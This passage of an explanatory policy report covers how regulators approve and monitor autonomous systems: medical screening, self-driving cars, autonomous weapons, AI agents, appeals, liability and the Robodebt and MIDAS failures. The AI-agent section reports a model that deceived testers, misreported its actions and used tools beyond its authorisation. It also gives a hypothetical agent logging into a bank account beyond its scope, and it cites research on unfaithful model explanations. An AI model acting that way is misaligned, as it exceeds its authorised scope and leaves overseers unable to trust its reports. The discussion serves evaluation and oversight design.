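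How much the bus driver can trust her result depends on how common retinopathy is among the patients at her practice. In the trial, about 73 percent of the people the system flagged had the disease. If only 80 of every 1,000 patients at her practice have it, a system with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag about 70 of them and miss 10. It would also flag about 97 people without it, so only 42 percent of the flagged patients would have the disease.

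IDx-DR's errors are tolerable largely because the system decides so little. A false alarm sends a healthy person to a specialist, who makes the final diagnosis, so nobody has surgery based on the software's result alone. A missed case is worse, because the patient may believe for a year that her eyes are healthy. But the practice can tell her to come back sooner if her sight changes, and without IDx-DR she might not have been examined at all. The FDA did not require the company to show that the system outperforms the care its patients would otherwise get, so an institution needs its own figures for that comparison.

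The FDA's authorisation covers adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes but no diagnosis of retinopathy, and only photographs taken with the Topcon NW400 camera. The FDA also requires the manufacturer to have a protocol for identifying technical changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Utah's agreement with Doctronic would have benefited from a similar protocol, because it allows updates without specifying when the count of reviewed patients restarts.

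Later versions can still get an easier test than the first. For a 2022 update, the company ran the new software on stored images from 850 participants in the original trial, according to Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3*. This is a fair way to check whether the update broke anything, but it cannot show how well the system works on patients or equipment unlike those in the original trial. A developer who tests repeatedly on the same images may also gradually fit the software to them.

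Few autonomous devices have followed. *Artificial intelligence in managing retinal disease* (2025) counted two systems with FDA approval to screen for diabetic retinopathy without human evaluation, IDx-DR and EyeArt, but the FDA had cleared a third, AEYE-DS, in 2022. The FDA publishes the devices it authorises but ordinarily keeps unsuccessful applications confidential, so hospitals and others outside the agency cannot easily find out how many autonomous devices it has refused, which kinds, or why.

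### The careful and competent driver

A driving system makes thousands of small decisions on every trip. Most have no single correct answer like the one the Wisconsin graders could supply for each eye, so British law compares the system with a human driver.

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the transport secretary may authorise a vehicle only if it passes the *self-driving test*. Lewis Silkin's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026) explains that the vehicle must have a feature intended to let it travel autonomously, and be able to do so safely and legally. The transport secretary must judge safety using a statement of principles. The Act's section *Statement of safety principles* (2024) sets two aims for this statement. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and their use must make British roads safer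 than they would otherwise be.

A careful and competent driver is much safer than an average one. Suppose that a tenth of drivers are drunk, exhausted or reckless and have 22 crashes per million miles, while the rest have 2. The average is then 0.1 × 22 + 0.9 × 2 = 4. A self-driving car with 3 crashes per million miles beats that average but crashes 50 percent more often than the careful drivers, so it would fail the Act's first aim. Whether it meets the second depends on whom it replaces, because the roads get safer when drunk drivers switch to it and more dangerous when careful drivers do.

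The safety charity RoSPA warned the government that comparing self-driving cars with human drivers as a whole can hide important differences, because people's driving varies with experience, impairment and conditions. A self-driving car may also be much safer than people on dry roads at noon but more dangerous in snow, which an annual average would conceal.

The phrase "careful and competent driver" comes from criminal law, where, as the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles* notes, it is the benchmark for judging how a person drove. No one keeps crash statistics for such drivers alone, but a court can ask how one would have handled the situation the defendant faced. The government's draft principles, which it published for consultation as *Automated vehicles* (2026) on 17 June, also focus on driving behaviour, covering control of the vehicle,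 perceiving and reacting to hazards, obeying traffic rules, dealing with other road users, and adapting to road conditions.

Judging a self-driving car's behaviour instead of counting its crashes lets a regulator spot bad driving on a test track, without waiting for an injury. If a ball rolls into the road and the car doesn't slow down, it has driven badly even if no child follows the ball. But the regulator must decide how much a careful driver would have slowed, and careful drivers would slow by different amounts.

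None of this is in full operation yet. The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, and the British Insurance Brokers' Association (BIBA, 2026) expects the final principles to go before Parliament in 2027. Beyond the Vote (2026), which summarises parliamentary papers, gives late 2027 as the date for the full framework and adds that officials will use the principles to evaluate each fleet's performance every year. Developers will therefore have to keep meeting the standard after their cars are approved.

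### What goes into a safety case

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, covering cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Such regulations ordinarily take effect six months after the UN notifies the participating countries, unless more than a fifth of them object. A parallel draft global technical regulation is meant for countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of seeking approval first. The law firm Sidley points out in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that it does not prescribe a single performance figure.

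The manufacturer must show that its system does not pose an unreasonable risk, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It does this mainly with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also needs a safety management system, a set of company procedures for finding and fixing hazards. Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on safety cases, safety management systems and monitoring vehicles in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session report reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs.

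A safety case starts with a claim narrow enough to check. A company might claim that its taxi can operate without a human driver in central Leeds, in daylight, at up to 30 miles an hour and with no snow on the ground. That claim depends on smaller ones, such as the claim that the taxi stops in time when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van.

The company might support this claim with 20,000 simulated pedestrians, 600 runs with dummies on a test track, and 40 real near misses from its trials. It then has to argue that this evidence supports the claim. If the simulation assumes dry brakes but the taxi will also drive in the rain, the simulated stops don't show how well it stops in wet weather. Finally, the company lists what would disprove the claim. If near misses behind parked vans are twice as common in service as the simulation predicted, the claim fails and the company has to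 restrict the taxi or fix it.

A safety case suits driving much better than a single test would, because a manufacturer can train a car to pass any fixed test. It also helps the examiner find the weakest part of the company's argument, in this example the rain, and ask the company for more evidence on that alone.

The people who write a safety case usually want the product approved, and they can assemble evidence for a conclusion they have already reached. Fourteen servicemen died when a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the people preparing the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because they assumed that an aircraft with a long service record was safe anyway. An examiner who only checked that each section was complete would have approved it, so examiners need their own engineers who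 are paid to look for flaws.

### California's permits and 275 million miles

California approves self-driving cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues one permit for testing with a safety driver, another for testing without one, and a third for deployment to the public. The California Public Utilities Commission decides whether the company may carry paying passengers. To test without a driver, the company must name the roads and conditions in which the car will operate, maintain a communication link between the car and a remote operator, and give the police a plan for dealing with the car. To deploy the car, the company must certify that it has judged the car safe based on its own tests. The state's rules do not specify a level of human driving that the car must match.

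Rules the department proposed in 2025 would add a minimum of 50,000 test miles at each stage for ordinary cars. By the rule of three, 50,000 miles with no crash would rule out only crash rates above one in about 17,000 miles. Americans report a crash to the police roughly once in 500,000 miles, so a car that crashes about thirty times as often could pass. The minimum is useful for catching a system that clearly isn't ready, which may be all the department intended.

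How many miles would be enough? Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, worked this out in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans then had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles of driving, or 0.0000000109 per mile. The rule of three gives the number of miles *n* that a fleet must drive without killing anyone to show, with 95 percent confidence, that its death rate is no higher:

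*n* ≈ 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

Driving 275 million miles without a death would show only that self-driving cars are probably no worse than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would cover about 22 million miles a year, so it would need twelve and a half years to drive that far. One death along the way would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. To estimate the death rate itself to within 20 percent, the fleet would have to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths, which at the human rate means 8.8 billion miles.

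The comparison is also with the average driver, and that average includes drunk drivers. If careful drivers have half the average death rate, a self-driving vehicle would have to drive 550 million miles without a death to show that it is as safe as they are. British roads have roughly half as many deaths per mile as American ones, so a British regulator would need a similar distance even for a comparison with the average British driver.

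Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot prove their cars are safe by test driving alone before putting them on sale. Less serious crashes are more common, so testing for them takes fewer miles. Against a benchmark of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that its rate is no higher.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has driven far enough for its crash rates to be compared with those of human drivers. In a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention*, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared 56.7 million driverless miles with estimated human crash rates in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, with a confidence interval from 39 to 99 percent. At junctions, they had 96 percent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles.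 In an earlier study with Waymo, the reinsurer Swiss Re examined 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo's cars and found two bodily injury claims, where it would have expected 26 from human drivers.

This is strong evidence that the cars injure fewer people than average drivers do on those streets. It is weak evidence about deaths, because average drivers would have caused only about 0.6 deaths in 56.7 million miles. Waymo's researchers produced the evidence, alone or jointly with others. That doesn't make it wrong, and insurance claims are hard for a company to manipulate. But the comparison depends heavily on the estimated human crash rate, which is hard to measure because people often don't report minor crashes. A regulator should have someone else recalculate that rate. The results also don't transfer to another company's cars, or to Waymo's cars in a city with snow.

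### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense also has a written procedure for weapons, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Every such weapon must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive gives no figure comparable to 85 percent or 275 million miles.

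Suppose a commander launches a drone to search ten kilometres of road for 40 minutes and attack any armoured vehicles it finds. After 25 minutes it destroys one that no person has looked at. But the commander chose the road, the kind of target and the time limit, and she knew, or should have known, whether civilians were likely to drive there.

The Congressional Research Service (2026) has told Congress that the directive requires broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but does not require a person to control it manually. The appropriate level of involvement varies with the weapon and the situation. The directive therefore does not require a human in the loop, as that term is usually defined.

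Senior officials review an autonomous weapon twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve it. Before the military fields it, the same officials must approve it again, except that the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering. The developers must show that the weapon can keep its attacks within the time and area the commander intended, and that it will break off or ask for instructions if it cannot. They must also plan for failures, train the operators, pass a legal review, and test the weapon under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts.

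The directive's latest revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to guide officials through the process, according to Breaking Defense. An official who worked on the revision told the publication that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system. The directive is a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, and its strictness depends on what three people consider appropriate.

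Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, do not need the senior review. Supervised weapons that defend a base or a crewed ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle are also exempt, as long as they fire at objects and not at people. The standard example is a naval gun that shoots down incoming missiles, and the exemption makes sense there because a sailor who had to approve each shot would approve some too late. Similar weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles are exempt too, although no crew is at risk, as are weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jamming. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, which is when officials are most likely to field a weapon before it is ready.

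On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, so a new version may have replaced the 2023 text. A Senate panel also approved rules on autonomous weapons that summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but the panel's approval alone does not make them law.

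Commentators disagree about what the update should change. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argues for tightening the directive's definitions, since people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants to treat the whole *kill chain*, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. This is the better point about approval, because a chain escapes the senior review if no single weapon in it is autonomous. One program could spot vehicles, another rank them and a third assign a missile to each, while an officer clicks through the results at one every ten seconds, much like the bank's employee who approves several hundred refusals a morning.

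In April 2026 the Pentagon approved targeting guidance that foresees a shift from systems in which a person initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Bloomberg obtained the document, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is a stricter promise than the directive contains, but it is not binding because the official only made it to a journalist.

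### The case for a treaty

Campaigners and many governments want international law to set the limits instead. Before a conference in Geneva in November 2026, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots called for negotiations on a binding agreement that would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) gives their reasons, which include unlawful killings, biased algorithms, and the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for crimes. They also argue that armies will be much harder to restrain once such weapons are standard equipment.

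The International Committee of the Red Cross also argues that a strike by the drone over the road is harder to predict than the path of a bullet. The commander who launches the drone does not know which vehicle it will hit, or exactly when, because that depends on what its sensors encounter. The law of war requires her to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage, and she cannot do that without knowing the strike's time, place and target.

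The United States has long argued that the law of war already applies to every weapon, and that autonomy could make attacks more precise and spare civilians. The new targeting guidance also cites the need for speed, because an enemy with autonomous weapons may act before a person can respond.

The argument from precision is partly factual. To support it, someone would have to show that the drone harms fewer civilians than a pilot with the same information would in the same kind of place. The directive does not require that comparison. The argument from speed is most persuasive for missile defence, where critics have the least to object to, and less persuasive for a drone that has 40 minutes to look for lorries.

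Precision would not settle the matter for everyone, though, because people also disagree about when a person has to judge. The directive's standard is defensible if the commander's judgment about the road and the 40 minutes counts as a judgment about the use of force, but far too weak if somebody must judge each target, however rarely the drone makes a mistake.

Another objection to a treaty is practical, since the states with the most advanced weapons may not sign it. Supporters can point to the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which changed the behavior of many armies even though the United States, Russia and China never joined. But Finland, Poland and the Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving that ban because of the threat from Russia, so such a ban may be weakest when a war seems near.

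The Geneva conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate binding rules. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed opening negotiations, but states agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028 (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The talks take place under a convention whose members decide by consensus, so a few states can block a proposal that most support. Activists blamed Russia and the United States for the outcome. Until at least 2028, each military will probably keep setting its own criteria.

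### An AI agent with no fixed task

All of these procedures assess a system for a task known in advance. IDx-DR examines retinas, and the drone looks for armoured vehicles. A general-purpose AI agent may both book flights and rewrite a company's payroll software, so reviewers cannot list every task and set a pass mark for each. They can instead test whether the agent does only what its user authorised and reports truthfully on what it did.

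OpenAI applied criteria of this kind to its own model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in September 2026. It had planned to release the model in October, in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, for complex tasks with less human help, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it reported its work to users (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

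In internal tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tried to use outside tools even when this could create safety risks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. It did improve at persisting when a task became hard. These results may be connected, because a model that keeps going when it meets an obstacle has more chances to bypass a deliberate restriction, though OpenAI has not publicly claimed that this is the cause.

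For example, suppose a company asks an agent to match 300 invoices to payments. The agent is allowed to read one folder and write to one spreadsheet. The testers leave the bank account password in a file the agent will open, and make five invoices impossible to match without a bank statement. The agent should report those five and stop. If it logs in to the bank, it has exceeded its scope, even if it then matches every invoice correctly.

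Testers must record the agent's actions separately from its own account. If it exceeds its scope in 30 of 1,000 runs but reports only 18 of them, a company that relied on its reports would put the rate at 1.8 percent instead of 3 percent. The 12 unreported cases are also more worrying, because the user has no reason to look for damage.

Short tests can make an agent look safer than it is. Let *v* be the chance that it leaves its scope at any one step. Over a task of *k* steps, the chance that it does so at least once is

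1 − (1 − *v*)ᵏ

if the steps are independent. With *v* at 1 in 10,000, a ten-step task goes wrong about once in 1,000 runs, and a 200-step task about once in 50. A result from ten-step tests therefore should not support permission for work that takes the agent all day.

An agent can also pass by asking for permission at every step, which would make it useless. Jain acknowledged that everything in safety and alignment involves a trade-off. As with Doctronic's escalations, a pass mark should depend on both how much work the agent finishes without asking and how often it oversteps.

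The decision to shelve the model is decent evidence that OpenAI's internal review can stop a product, because refusing a release a month before its planned date is expensive. It is much weaker evidence that the review applies the right standard. Rai and NDTV Profit report no pass mark, number of test runs or failure rate, so readers cannot tell how far the model fell short or how close earlier models came to failing. Outsiders could confirm that the model was not released and run their own scope tests on its predecessor, which was already in use, but they would need OpenAI to give them access to the unreleased model to test it.

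A developer that tests and approves its own model has an incentive to relax the standard when business is poor. OpenAI intends to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. If a later version passes, outsiders could find out whether the model had improved or the test had become easier if OpenAI deposited the test and its pass mark with an independent evaluator now, and let that evaluator run it on the new version with access to the complete record of the agent's actions. Florida's attorney general has asked a court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI deploying new models without external safety verification. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that government frameworks have a necessary role in setting broad standards.

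An institution that wants to use an agent doesn't have to wait for any of this. It cannot certify a general-purpose model, but it can certify an agent for one job. The company with the invoices can restrict the agent to one folder and one spreadsheet, block its internet access, and test it on the company's past invoices. This makes the agent more like IDx-DR, with a defined task, population of cases and limit of use, so the company can set a target and find out whether the agent meets it. The company should enforce the restrictions in its own systems, not merely write them into the agent's instructions, because they have to hold even if the agent tries to get around them.

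## Appeal, liability and withdrawal once no one reviews first

Even a carefully approved system will decide some cases wrongly. When nobody reviews its decisions first, the person harmed by a mistake is often the first to notice it. She needs a way to get the decision changed and someone who must pay for the harm, and the institution must be able to stop the system before it harms others in the same way.

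### The right to have a person look again

Under Article 22(3) of the GDPR, an organisation that automates a decision on the basis of a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express her point of view and contest the decision. If a statute authorises the automation instead, the statute must contain its own safeguards. A loan applicant can therefore rely on Article 22(3), while the warehouse worker with multiple sclerosis depends on the safeguards in her country's benefits law.

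Article 22C of the UK GDPR gives much the same rights for every solely automated decision with significant effects. Neither article specifies who must review the case or what the reviewer must read.

Colorado's Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives people a weaker right to review but is more specific about the reviewer. According to the law firm Duane Morris, people can ask for meaningful human review of an adverse decision that a system materially influenced, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under rules the state proposed in August 2026, the reviewer should not be the person who made the original decision, or that person's subordinate, whenever feasible. The reviewer would also need training in the subject and protection from pressure and retaliation, and could not use an automated system for the review.

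| | GDPR Article 22(3) | UK Article 22C | Colorado's Act and proposed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated, based on contract or consent | Solely automated, with significant effects | Adverse, and materially influenced by a system |
| Reviewer | A human, not further described | A human, not further described | Trained, protected and, where feasible, independent |
| Effect of the decision during review | No rule | No rule | Suspended where possible |
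| Exception for cost | None | None | Review only if commercially reasonable |

An organisation could use the exception for cost to refuse most reviews, so the proposed rules require it to prove that a review would be unreasonable. The organisation would have to weigh the harm to the person, whether that harm is reversible, the cost of the review, and whether qualified reviewers are available, among other things. If the decision severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic human need, the rules presume that a review is reasonable.

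These limits are sensible, but a shortage of reviewers is a poor excuse if the organisation dismissed its reviewers when it automated. An examiner can prevent such a shortage by making a minimum number of reviewers a condition of the permission.

### 2,000 wrong decisions and 200 appeals

Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 2 percent of them wrong. If one in ten of the 2,000 people affected appeals, and all 200 appeals succeed, 1,800 wrong decisions stand. Reducing the error rate from 2 to 1.8 percent would prevent as many wrong decisions as the appeal procedure corrects.

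More generally, let *N* be the number of decisions, *e* the error rate, *a* the share of wronged people who appeal, and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed. The number of errors that stand is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *a* × *s*)

If reviewers recognise only 80 percent of the justified appeals, 1,840 errors stand. Even with perfect reviewers, nine in ten of the wronged people would have to appeal to bring that number down to 200. An appeal procedure is valuable to those who use it, but an institution should not accept a higher error rate because it offers one.

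The examiner should also ask who appeals. People who receive too much money rarely complain, so appeals reveal almost nothing about wrong approvals. Among people who are wrongly refused, some groups appeal less often than others. Suppose half of the 2,000 know how to write to an agency, and 16 percent of them appeal, while only 4 percent of the other half do. The overall rate is still one in ten, but 840 errors remain uncorrected in the first group and 960 in the second, even though the system made 1,000 errors in each.

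For the same reason, a low number of appeals is weak evidence that the system is accurate, because people may not appeal if they don't understand the agency's letters.

An institution can correct many more errors if it uses each appeal to look for other cases with the same fault. Suppose 1,200 of the 2,000 errors happened because the system misread one kind of payslip, and about 120 of the people affected appeal. If the reviewer corrects only their cases, the other 1,080 errors stand. If she reports the fault and the agency searches for every decision that used such a payslip, it can correct all 1,200. That leaves 720 uncorrected errors, all from other causes, instead of 1,800. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's guide *Automated Decision-making* (2025) advises Australian government agencies to have a way to assess the scale of an error and correct it without waiting for complaints.

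### Explaining a refusal

People who do not know why a system refused them cannot easily tell whether to appeal. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the EU decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated credit assessment found CK not creditworthy enough. CK asked the credit agency how it had reached that result, and the two disagreed about how much the agency had to disclose.

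The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to CK's data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

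A bank might therefore tell an applicant that it refused her loan because of an unpaid debt of 340 euros and would have approved it without that entry. If the debt belongs to someone else with the same name, she will know what to dispute, whereas she could do very little if the bank gave her only a score of 540.

Decisions by language models are harder to explain. In April 2026 the Dutch data protection authority published a draft that reportedly makes it nearly impossible for an opaque language model to make a compliant decision. There is good reason to be strict, because a language model can give plausible reasons for any decision, and those reasons may have little to do with what led to it. In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models sample questions in which the correct answer was always the first option. The models then chose the first option more often, but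 their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Those models are old, but an institution would have to run a similar test on a new one before relying on its explanations.

The best objection to such a strict standard is that the Court seems to accept an explanation that the bank can give without understanding the model's inner workings. The bank can run the application with and without the debt, repeating each version because a language model may answer differently each time. If the model refuses the loan in 97 of 100 runs with the debt and in four of 100 without it, the bank can honestly give the debt as the reason. If the figures are 60 and 45, it cannot, and it probably should not let that model decide.

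An institution can also avoid much of the problem by using the model only to extract facts. The model would read an applicant's bank statements and record her income and debts, and a published rule would determine whether she gets the loan. She could check the facts and the rule separately. This works for loans with clear conditions but not for decisions that no rule can settle. A draft is not binding, but the Court's judgment already applies, so an examiner should at least require the kind of explanation that CK was entitled to.

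### Who pays for a wrong renewal in Utah

Suppose Doctronic's system renews the retired miner's metformin even though his kidneys have deteriorated, and he spends nine days in hospital. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy waives enforcement by the state's licensing division but preserves any legal remedy he has against the company. Doctronic must also protect the AI office and the licensing division from claims arising from the pilot, so those agencies should not bear the cost if he sues.

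Under the agreement, the licensing division also will not discipline a clinician who works for Doctronic merely for being the named prescriber, provided she does not deal directly with the patient. An ordinary prescription names the person who made the decision, but once the system acts alone, the named clinician may never have heard of the patient. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), Nolla's chief executive confirmed that each of its acne prescriptions will also carry a clinician's name, even though no person writes it.

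Jaiswal, Gorijavolu and colleagues criticised Doctronic's arrangement in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in August 2026. As Nonalgorithmic summarises their argument, a doctor who wrongly renews a prescription can lose their licence, answers to a board and has a malpractice insurer. In the automated service, responsibility is spread across the developer, a physician who reviewed earlier requests, the state agency, the pharmacy, and the patient who accepted the terms of service. Those terms deny that the service creates a physician-patient relationship, cap damages and require individual arbitration.

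The patient may also lack evidence. The agreement exempts Doctronic's AI from the usual duty to keep a medical record and make it available to each patient. The company promised in its proposal to log every decision point, but the agreement does not give the patient a right to see the log. Without the log, he would have trouble proving that the chatbot never asked about his kidneys.

The state had defended the pilot before the article appeared. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it. The Utah Department of Commerce refused in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. The response did not discuss who would pay for an injury. According to Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* (2026), the board's chair, Alan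 Smith, raised that question publicly in June, speaking for himself.

The state's best answer on liability is in the agreements. Holland & Knight point out that three later agreements do not shield the companies or their clinicians from liability or change the professional standard of care. TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot* reports that Legion's agreement also preserves patients' legal remedies. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state claims to have made the liability provisions clearer in its agreement with August AI, one of the newest.

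So Utah has not given these companies immunity, but that does not answer the complaint about Doctronic's terms of service. Such terms can make a remedy much less valuable even if the state preserves it. The state could bar participating companies from enforcing damages caps or compulsory arbitration against injured patients, and require them to keep records until the deadline for suing has passed.

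It could also require compensation directly. JD Supra's *Utah Approves AI for Prescription Refill Process* notes that Utah's statute defines regulatory mitigation to include restitution to users, but the Doctronic agreement contains no such term. The agreement also doesn't require the company to carry malpractice insurance, although JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describes the cover as contractual. Doctronic carries insurance but could cancel it without breaching the agreement.

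The question of who pays also affects how safe the system will be. Suppose one renewal in 10,000 causes an injury that costs $200,000. That is $20 per renewal, five times Doctronic's $4 fee. If the company had to pay, it would need to raise its price or reduce the risk. If its terms capped each payout at $1,000, the injuries would cost it ten cents per renewal, and patients or their insurers would bear the other $19.90. (All of these figures except the fee are invented.)

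### Developer, deployer, insurer or official

Developers are usually best placed to fix a faulty system, which is a good reason to make them pay for the harm it causes. New EU product liability rules, which apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, treat software as a product. Courts may presume that the software was defective if technical complexity makes the defect excessively difficult to prove. The rules cover only death, injury, damaged property and lost data, so they could help a patient like the miner but not someone who lost a house because a bank wrongly refused her a mortgage.

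The deployer, the institution that uses the system, chose it and decided which cases it would handle. The injured person also knows who the deployer is. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable for wrong information about fares that its website's chatbot had given a customer. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which would have left the customer with nobody to claim from. However, a small clinic might not be able to pay for a serious injury or negotiate a contract requiring the developer to reimburse it.

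An insurer can pay a victim before anyone establishes who was at fault. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer compensates the victim and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible. An injured pedestrian does not have to find out whether the camera or the software failed. The insurer also has a reason to charge more for dangerous systems, but it needs claims data to do this well, and a new AI agent has none.

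A named official cannot pay much compensation, but she can answer for the decision to use the system. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommends that a law authorising automated decisions name the position ultimately responsible for them, such as the secretary of a department. This is useful only if the official receives the audit results and can switch the system off. Otherwise she takes the blame for a system she can't control.

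For most proposals, the deployer should probably compensate the injured person, carry compulsory insurance, and recover what it can from the developer. Separately, a named official should have to justify keeping the system in use.

### Robodebt and MIDAS

Two government systems show how much damage an institution can do if it removes human review without these protections. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Their entitlement depended on their income in each fortnight, but the tax office supplied annual figures. When someone did not provide payslips or other evidence, the system could divide her annual income by 26 and use the result as her income for each fortnight.

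Suppose a student earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Robodebt would average her earnings over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden A$13,000, and the system would calculate a debt. Before Robodebt, staff often checked such discrepancies with employers. Under the scheme, recipients had to disprove the debts themselves, sometimes years later.

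When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The royal commission that investigated the scheme called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" in its 2023 report.

Appeals helped the people who made them but did not stop the scheme. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not challenge his ruling in a higher forum, where the result would have been public. It kept relying on averages alone until November 2019.

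Michigan's MIDAS system, which accused people of unemployment fraud, was even less accurate. The 93 percent error rate that Crootof and colleagues cite comes from an early review of about 22,000 cases. The unemployment agency later reviewed all 62,784 fraud findings from October 2013 to August 2015:

| | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% | About 34,200 |
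| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | About 9,900 |
| All | 62,784 | 70% | About 44,100 |

The agency could demand a penalty of four times the benefits, plus interest. People had 30 days to appeal, but many did not see the notice in time. The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022, seven years after the automated findings ended, the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that the victims could seek damages for a violation of their constitutional rights. The state then settled for $20 million.

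Both systems used much simpler software than today's AI, so their error rates do not predict how often a modern system would be wrong. A language model could have avoided some of these mistakes by reading the student's payslips. But the software's simplicity did not protect anyone, because the department kept averaging even though a competent accountant could have explained in five minutes why it was wrong. An institution using a better system can still put the burden of proof on the person affected, send notices that nobody reads, collect money before hearing the appeal, and treat each successful appeal as an isolated case.

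Once the Australian government accepted that income averaging was unlawful, it could search its records for every debt based on it. A learned model's mistakes may have no common cause to search for, so the institution might have to review far more cases by hand to find the people it has wronged.

### When to stop the system

Nothing obliged either agency to stop at a particular error rate. Utah's agreement with Doctronic is better in one respect, since it expires after a year unless the state extends it. If Doctronic breaches its obligations, the AI office can demand a plan, and the agreement ends if the company cannot produce an adequate one. The Department of Commerce also claims "absolute authority" to modify or cancel the pilot if the system misses its safety benchmarks. But those benchmarks have no numbers, so the company can always argue for more time.

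An examiner can set those numbers in advance. Suppose the system that makes 100,000 decisions a year has an approved error rate of 2 percent. Every month, staff redo a random 400 of its roughly 8,300 decisions without seeing what the system decided. At six minutes each, this takes 40 hours. They would expect to find about eight errors, and the institution commits to suspending the system if they find 16 or more.

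If the true error rate is still 2 percent, chance alone will trigger a suspension about once in ten years. If the rate has risen to 5 percent, a single month's sample has about an 85 percent chance of detecting the increase. If it has risen to 3 percent, the chance is about 15 percent, so the institution should also combine the results from several months. As in the original trial, refusals and small groups need their own samples.

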